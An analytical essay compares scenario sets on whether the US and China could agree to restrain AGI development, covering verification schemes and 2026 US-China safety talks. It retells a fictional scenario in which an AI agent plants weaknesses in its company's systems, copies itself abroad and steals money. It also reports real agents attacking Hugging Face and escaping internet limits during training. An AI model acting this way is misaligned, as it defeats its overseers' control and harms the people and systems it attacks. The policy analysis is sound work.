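Pavel and colleagues describe the two powers as being in a prisoner's dilemma, stable for now but "perennially on the verge of tipping into mutual destruction". Part of their scenario fits that description, since both governments evade the treaty to gain an advantage. But both also seriously worry that their own AGI will cause a disaster, and each suspects the other of cheating, which fits a coordination game better. In RAND's own model of two countries, an accident that raised both governments' estimates of how harmful a disaster would be could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

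If the governments are in a coordination game, better inspections could be enough to make the treaty last, because they would show each side that the other is complying. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if a government that catches its rival cheating responds in a way that leaves the rival worse off than if it had complied. The treaty in The Corked Bottle has patchy inspections and no penalties, so it would probably fail in both games. The scenario is therefore a good warning against designing a treaty that way, but it is weak evidence about whether a well-designed treaty would last.

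Pavel and colleagues compare the scenario to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Washington and Moscow signed in 1987 while both continued to develop other weapons. The comparison is more hopeful than they suggest, because by June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, and each side had inspected the other. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it. But AI experiments are harder to count than missiles, so a treaty on AGI might be harder to verify.

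### Three agreements in the CFG scenarios

CFG's Diplomacy scenario, which is far more detailed, also begins with an accident. Nova, an AI agent made by the fictional company FrontierAI, secretly puts weaknesses into the company's computer systems while helping to improve their security. Months later, a user asks it to make quick money from cryptocurrency. Nova finds one of the weaknesses, copies itself to rented servers abroad and collects about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft, before the company and the US military shut it down.

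The sum is small, but the public is frightened. Governments meet in Washington, jointly fund safety research and discuss an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A year later, another fictional company warns that it can no longer control the risks of its newest model, and asks the United States and China to ban all models above a certain capability level, including those used only internally.

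The two presidents talk on a hotline set up after the Nova accident. Neither will stop AI work at home, because neither can be sure the other has no secret project. But they agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models and to ban open models trained with more than 10²⁷ calculations. Each can check the other's compliance fairly easily because public releases are visible to everyone, but this also means the agreement covers only the part of AI development that is already easy to see.

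The story then splits into two endings. In Licensed Utopia, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI models and, within six months, find a reliable way to control advanced systems. In late 2031 the United States, China, the European Union and dozens of other countries sign a treaty. It lets companies build models up to a capability limit, which the members can raise each year by a large majority. Licensed companies accept audits, on-site inspections and a 25% tax, and the members share the revenue according to population and need. The IAEA enforces the rules.

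In Unstable Pause, safety research falls behind. AI systems stop reasoning in language that people can read, which makes them harder to inspect. Outside scientists cannot study the best models, because companies may not release them and the American and Chinese governments are reluctant to share them. In mid-2031 FrontierAI's chief executive tells a new American president that its latest system would secure the country's scientific lead over China. The president allows a one-year trial on classified computers, and China starts its own within days. Both governments call the trials confidence-building measures, but their generals treat them as a sprint.

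The politics in CFG's two endings, Licensed Utopia and Unstable Pause, are the same until early 2029, and the main difference afterwards is a scientific discovery in Licensed Utopia. That ending is therefore about sharing a technology that people have already learned to control. Restraint matters most before they learn to control it, and in Unstable Pause, the ending that tests restraint, governments hold back for little more than two years. Joint research helps produce the discovery in Licensed Utopia, so CFG gives some reason to think that cooperation could create the conditions for more cooperation. But a government could not count on getting the discovery in time.

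CFG's most detailed account of checking compliance is in its Arms Race scenario. In July 2028 China offers a joint pause on military AI, tied to its demands over Taiwan, and the United States refuses because it could not verify compliance. China invades Taiwan in one ending. In the other, Multipolar World, it blockades the island and threatens nuclear action, and Washington agrees to pause some military AI programmes if Beijing does the same. The United States also forgoes further limits on chip exports, and China lifts tariffs and guarantees supplies of critical minerals.

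Third-party auditors then move into the main data centres and chip factories, using satellite images, tamper-evident cameras and systems that track hardware. But someone could threaten an auditor or alter the footage, and more efficient methods might let a country train a dangerous model at a small hidden site. Ordinary commercial use also becomes hard to distinguish from improving a model, so governments restrict commercial AI heavily and markets fall further. Each side repeatedly accuses the other of cheating, but neither escalates on evidence it cannot confirm. Everyone is waiting for new chips that would record and restrict training.

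This ending depicts arms control more convincingly than Licensed Utopia does, because the states still distrust each other and give up a great deal for the agreement. Its weak point is that the treaty results from a nuclear standoff. Few governments would choose that route, and the same crisis leads to war in the scenario's other ending.

### Building the means to stop

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, before deciding whether to use it. Governments would know where the specialised chips are, monitor how their owners use them and have emergency plans. If the world then chose to stop, it would move from a short pause to a long moratorium. Work would resume only when researchers had good reason to think it safe, which might take decades.

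Separating the two decisions makes cooperation easier to start. A government that does not worry about losing control of AI could still want the Off Switch to protect against terrorism or sudden instability. Separating them also deals with the problem that ruins the treaty in The Corked Bottle and limits the first agreement in Diplomacy. In both stories, an accident makes governments willing to act before they have good ways to inspect each other.

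Barnett and Scher do not explain what would cause governments to cooperate. Their list of about 400 research questions includes how to create a common understanding of the risks and how to persuade governments to build the Off Switch. They have good reasons to leave these questions open, since they are writing a research agenda and not a forecast, and they accept that there may be no consensus on a halt today. But governments would have to pay for an elaborate inspection system before any disaster had frightened them into it.

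Barnett and Scher compare a halt with three other trajectories:

- In the US National Project, Washington races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. They base this on the ideas of Aschenbrenner and Amodei.
- In Light-Touch, companies continue with little regulation, as they largely do now.
- In Threat of Sabotage, countries go slowly because they fear that their rivals will damage their projects. This is restraint without a treaty, and it works only if security is strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt each other's work.

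Each of the four trajectories has a rating for the risks of losing control of AI, misuse, war and a lasting bad regime. Off Switch and Halt is rated low for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium for a lasting bad regime. No other trajectory has a lower rating for any of these risks. The US National Project is rated high for all of them except misuse.

These ratings seem to be for a halt that works. If both powers evaded it, as in The Corked Bottle, the risks of war and of losing control would surely be higher. Barnett and Scher separately list drawbacks of a halt, including that it is difficult to implement, delays the benefits of AI and is "not a complete strategy". But although they count the difficulty of staying ahead against the US National Project, they do not seem to factor the difficulty of keeping a promise to halt into the halt's ratings.

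### Cooperation as a recommendation

Of the scenarios by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, Precarious Precipice comes closest to restraint. In it, AI in 2030 outperforms people at many tasks but not all, and may be one discovery away from AGI. The scenario ends with the economy growing quickly and more and more people wanting governments to keep these benefits and prevent AGI and ASI.

In two notes, the authors consider what would happen if governments enforced a plateau in AI progress through a coordinated global ban. They expect the ban to be hard to maintain, but think a world that managed it could be highly prosperous and much safer than one where progress had stalled on its own. A natural plateau could end at any moment, so its safety would depend on luck. An enforced plateau may be the most attractive future in their report, but they did not make it a scenario.

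The report's recommendations go further than those of most other scenario sets. It proposes that nobody develop AGI or ASI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Scientists would help define the thresholds, and citizens would be consulted about how much risk to accept. If the United States and China are unwilling, the report recommends that other countries lay the foundations of an agreement that the two could join later. It also suggests that countries agree on limits to how widely they use AI, because a country that limited its use alone might fall behind.

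Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat scenarios as problems and cooperation as the response, much as the UK Government Office for Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios. This division is sensible, but it leaves the recommended policy untested, so a reader cannot see what would happen to the ban if one power refused to sign, or signed and then left. RAND at least tests its treaty in this way, even if the treaty fails.

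The table compares the scenarios on the four things a planner needs to know. "Imposed plateau" refers to the version of Precarious Precipice described in the notes.

| Story | Cause | What governments limit | Check on compliance | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Corked Bottle | An AI accident | AGI development | Monitors at data centres, with gaps | Left open, with both sides cheating |
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | A shared wish to stay ahead | Rivals' access to chips, data and AGI | None described | A wider lead for the allies |
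| Licensed Utopia | An AI accident, then a safety discovery | Capability, through licences | Audits and inspections | Limits rise as members agree |
| Unstable Pause | An AI accident | Public release of models | Easy for releases, none for internal work | Both powers resume |
| Multipolar World | A nuclear standoff | Some military AI | Auditors, satellites, cameras and hardware tracking | Left open, awaiting new chips |
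| Off Switch and Halt | Left for research | All dangerous AI development | Monitoring of chips and their use | Work resumes when safe |
| Imposed plateau | Fear of AGI and ASI | AGI and ASI | Recommended, not designed | Left open |

### How authors' preferences shape the stories

Barnett and Scher openly favor a halt because they expect ASI, if built soon, to lead by default to a loss of control that probably ends in human extinction. Anyone who believes this will prefer almost any halt to almost any race, and will spend more effort on designing the halt than on asking who might cheat. Cass-Beggs works for an initiative whose stated purpose is to advance international governance of AI risks, and the scenarios show what could go wrong without such governance.

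Pavel and colleagues do not argue for a race, but rivalry shapes the treaty in their scenario The Corked Bottle just as strongly. They assume that AI leaves "the fundamental geopolitical rivalry" unaltered, so the accident frightens both governments without changing what they want from each other. That assumption makes cheating almost certain. They also measure success by gains in relative power, which works against restraint, because a halt that both sides respected would leave relative power roughly unchanged.

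CFG's set includes both a cooperative and a competitive world, and cooperation fails in one ending of each. It is the most balanced of the sets on this subject, but its assumptions also shape much of what happens. One assumption in Diplomacy is that a crisis sparks international cooperation, and one in Arms Race is that no one can verify what anyone else is doing. CFG is based in Brussels, and Europe benefits from the agreements in its scenarios. In Diplomacy, the European Union pledges 35% of the computing power in its new AI centres to safety research. In Multipolar World, it becomes a third great power in AI on the grounds that it cannot monitor what it does not understand.

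Method alone does not explain these differences. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025), the paper version of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) scenarios, describes consulting experts and systematically combining uncertain factors, which is broadly how RAND built its grid. The CFG researchers also took inspiration from an earlier RAND study when testing AI's progress against geopolitical shocks. Their advisers included Cass-Beggs, da Mota and RAND's Jeff Alstott, though the three did not necessarily endorse the results.

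Since so much depends on a few assumptions, an official could learn more by moving them between stories. The Corked Bottle would be a different test if it had the auditors and hardware tracking of Multipolar World. Off Switch and Halt would be a harder test if both powers were secretly trying to evade the halt. Barnett and Scher propose finishing the inspection system before anyone needs it, but no set includes a story in which governments do that before the accident.

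## Whether cooperative futures are neglected or rightly doubted

Premise 6 of the race argument is that states could not rely on an agreement to hold back. If that is true, there is good reason for so few scenarios to depict restraint, and for the treaty to fail in RAND's The Corked Bottle. Critics answer that officials doubt such agreements partly because the scenarios they read almost never show one working.

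The critics are right that restraint scenarios are few and mostly lack detail. Even in CFG's accounts of agreements between rivals, which are more detailed than RAND's, AI development never stops for long.

Even if restraint is unlikely, that does not justify this gap, because Pavel and colleagues at RAND chose their futures for impact rather than probability. Even a successful halt would need a plan, because governments would have to register chips, train inspectors and decide what to do about countries that refused to join, and they could hardly work all that out in the weeks after an accident.

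It is much harder to show that the gap narrows what officials consider. Scott argues that the language of a race pushes aside ideas such as the global commons in favour of national dominance, but he does not measure the effect. His main example, the space race, partly weakens his argument. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, two and a half years before the Moon landing. The two governments were racing in public, but they still agreed to ban actions that neither wanted the other to take.

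### What vivid stories do to judgement

Psychologists have found that imagining an event makes people think it more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did.

Experts make a similar mistake. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters at a conference how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. The second group's average answer was 0.47%, against 0.14% for the first, although a break after an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion made the break easier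 to believe by supplying a cause.

The political scientist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had experts work through many detailed futures for Canada and Japan. The experts raised their probability estimates for so many of these futures that the total came to well over 100%.

These findings make the critics' claim plausible. An official who has read in detail how the United States wins in The New '90s will probably think that future more likely, even if a notice warns that it is not a prediction. But none of these experiments involved officials choosing a policy, and RAND's exercises, which sometimes included officials, had no comparison group that read a different story. Any vivid story would also have this effect, so a minister who had just read CFG's Licensed Utopia might expect too much of a treaty.

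### Reasons to doubt an agreement

Even without reading any scenarios, an official would have reason to distrust an agreement on AI, because violations would be hard to detect. A model fits on a portable drive, and a team improving algorithms looks from outside like any other group of programmers.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into an arms-control "dead zone". Nuclear weapons depend on a few recognisable facilities, whereas AI is spread through the whole economy and its military uses often work exactly like its civilian ones. Inspectors looking for military uses would have to see commercial and military secrets, which governments do not want to show.

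The proposed solution is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to charge governments higher prices or to avoid losing access to valuable markets. Recognisable military AI could make armies easier to inspect, but it would do little to slow a race to AGI, because a state could build AGI as a civilian system and adapt it later. The dead zone is also less of a problem for a limit on all large models, because inspectors would only need to check that nobody is training one, whether for civilian or military use.

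Governments are also more tempted to cheat when cheating could win them a decisive advantage, and they have cheated for much smaller gains. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after the senior scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989.

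Inspections can fail too. During the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium in buildings the inspectors did not see. The inspectors discovered this only after Iraq's defeat in 1991.

### Agreements that lasted between enemies

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, survived both hostility and cheating. Each side checked on the other mainly by satellite. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

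The cheating did not destroy the treaty, partly because the radar was huge and took years to build, so the Americans had time to protest. The radar also could not have won a war by itself. An agreement can survive some cheating if the other side notices it before it changes the balance of power.

A very large training run meets the first condition fairly well, because it needs a great deal of electricity and thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few factories can make. Whether cheating would change the balance of power before anyone noticed depends on premise 2, that the prize is decisive. Someone who thinks a lead of a few months would be decisive has to demand almost perfect inspections, and will probably conclude that no treaty is safe. Someone who thinks a nuclear power could live with being a few months behind can accept inspections that miss some cheating. Much of the disagreement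 about verification is therefore a disagreement about whether the prize is decisive.

### A verification scheme step by step

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced Barnett and Scher's research agenda on the Off Switch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI development before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research. The agreement could last for decades, and the two countries would be the first members of the executive council that runs it.

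The plan measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The coalition bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need its approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are free.
2. Intelligence agencies and police find existing AI chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.
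3. The coalition tracks new chips from the factories that make them.
4. Owners may keep no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.
5. Inspectors with physical access to the chips check whether people are using them to run existing models or to train new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of these visits.
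6. Members ban research that would lead towards ASI or make the agreement harder to verify. They check through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and inspectors make sure that approved training runs use no unfamiliar methods.
7. Members respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions at first, and with stronger measures if those fail.

The ban would cover training runs as large as some already completed. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and nobody could repeat that run. People could still use existing models and build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

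The limit of 16 chips is tight enough to matter. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the point at which a run needs approval, and about two years to reach the banned level.

### Where the scheme could fail

The first difficulty is finding the existing chips. If the world has ten million of them and the coalition finds 99.9%, the missing 10,000 could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in six months, 160 times the banned level. Scher and colleagues recognise that the number of hidden chips matters more than the share, and they reject voluntary registration because each government would assume that the other was hiding some. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would still need a lot of power and cooling, so satellites and electricity records might reveal it. Several hundred chips would be much harder to find, and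 could still exceed the limit several times over in six months.

Better algorithms would undermine the limits even if the coalition found every chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. If secret research kept up that pace, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could match one of 10²⁴ operations today. Progress could also jump with little warning, as the transformer alone was worth about two years of it.

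The plan therefore has to restrict research, which is probably its weakest part. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for a government to identify and interview them. But Biopreparat also employed tens of thousands of people, and it ran for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. If AI systems came to do more of the research, a secret project would involve even fewer people who might reveal it.

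The plan also depends on starting early. Scher and colleagues think it would be enough if governments adopted it immediately, but might not be if they waited. If a model that could automate much of AI research already existed, inspectors would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained. They would then have to inspect ordinary commercial use, which brings back the problem of the dead zone.

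A country could also leave the agreement openly and start training on chips it still had. Destroying the chips and the factories would give other countries perhaps ten years or more to respond, but it would also take away the AI people already use. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips and rely on political will to stop a country that breaks out. They accept that leaders who feared a secret project might one day abandon the agreement and build ASI themselves.

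Premise 6 is too strong as a claim about every agreement, but a planner could reasonably believe it about a permanent halt. A limit on the largest training runs looks possible to verify for a few years, which would be long enough to be useful if both governments mainly feared an accident. A decades-long ban on research looks much harder to verify.

The alternatives that Scher and colleagues consider would gain less time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries made an agreement but nobody enforced it elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

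They also accept that the political will for their plan does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stronger ones later, as arms-control agreements have often done.

### Companies that paused

In 2026 some companies paused some of their training before any government required it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, after an agent in a training run got past limits on its internet access, the company said it would also pause other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

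Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed that AI companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries then cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But Amodei limited the slowdown to what democracies' lead over China allows, so his proposal assumes that the race goes on.

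No scenario set from RAND, CNAS, CFG, MIRI or the Canadian workshop centers on a company stopping its own training. CFG's Diplomacy scenario comes closest, but its worried company asks governments to impose a ban on everyone. In RAND's AGI Coup, cautious developers fall behind. Neither scenario allows for a case like OpenAI's, where the company had its own reason to stop because its systems were breaking into other people's computers.

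The pauses are only weak evidence that rivals can trust each other. The companies chose what to stop and when to start again, and outsiders had few ways to check. A company whose Chinese rivals are months behind also risks little by stopping for two weeks.

The White House has so far asked companies for internal controls rather than a slower pace. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines. By the end of the month, the companies are to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models. They are also to announce how they will prevent models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January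 2027.

The accord does not limit any training run, and the companies hire their own auditors. It could still help a later agreement, because the auditors would gain experience examining advanced models, which international inspectors would need.

Others want governments to go much further. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

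### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have begun to cooperate on safety without slowing AI development. In Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit to the United States later that week, the two countries agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents.

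CFG's Diplomacy got this sequence roughly right, with a hotline set up after an incident involving an AI agent. But its fictional presidents then restrict new models, while the published results of the real summits include no limit on what companies may build or release.

Even the hotline needs more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to tell the other side. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, suggested that the next talks define a major risk, set reporting deadlines, and decide what happens to a side that fails to report. A penalty for failing to report would go further than anything in The Corked Bottle.

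Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that an intrusion by AI agents into a Chinese power grid was not a deliberate attack. A phone call would help, but Beijing would probably want to see the agents' records, which might contain an American company's secrets.

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this on television the next day, but VOA found no mention of it in any written statement from the summit. The promise is easy to make because each army has its own reasons to keep commanders in charge. Compliance would be very hard to check, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone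 would monitor it.

Bessent also said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The two governments set the next round of their dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

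American officials spoke of a race in the same week that they held these talks with China, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that race scenarios crowd out cooperation. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to talk. On that view, officials who believe they are losing the race would be the least willing to negotiate.

A weaker version of the charge could still be true. Nothing on the published agendas would slow AGI development, and officials who have read only about treaties that fail might never think to propose a limit. But they might instead have considered a limit and judged it hopeless. Chan himself calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that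 relations between the two countries allow. He believes China is close enough behind to expect to catch up, which makes any agreement harder.

According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on an AI safety pact at its Manchester summit in November 2027. He would need the approval of both Washington and Beijing, and few people know yet what the pact would contain.
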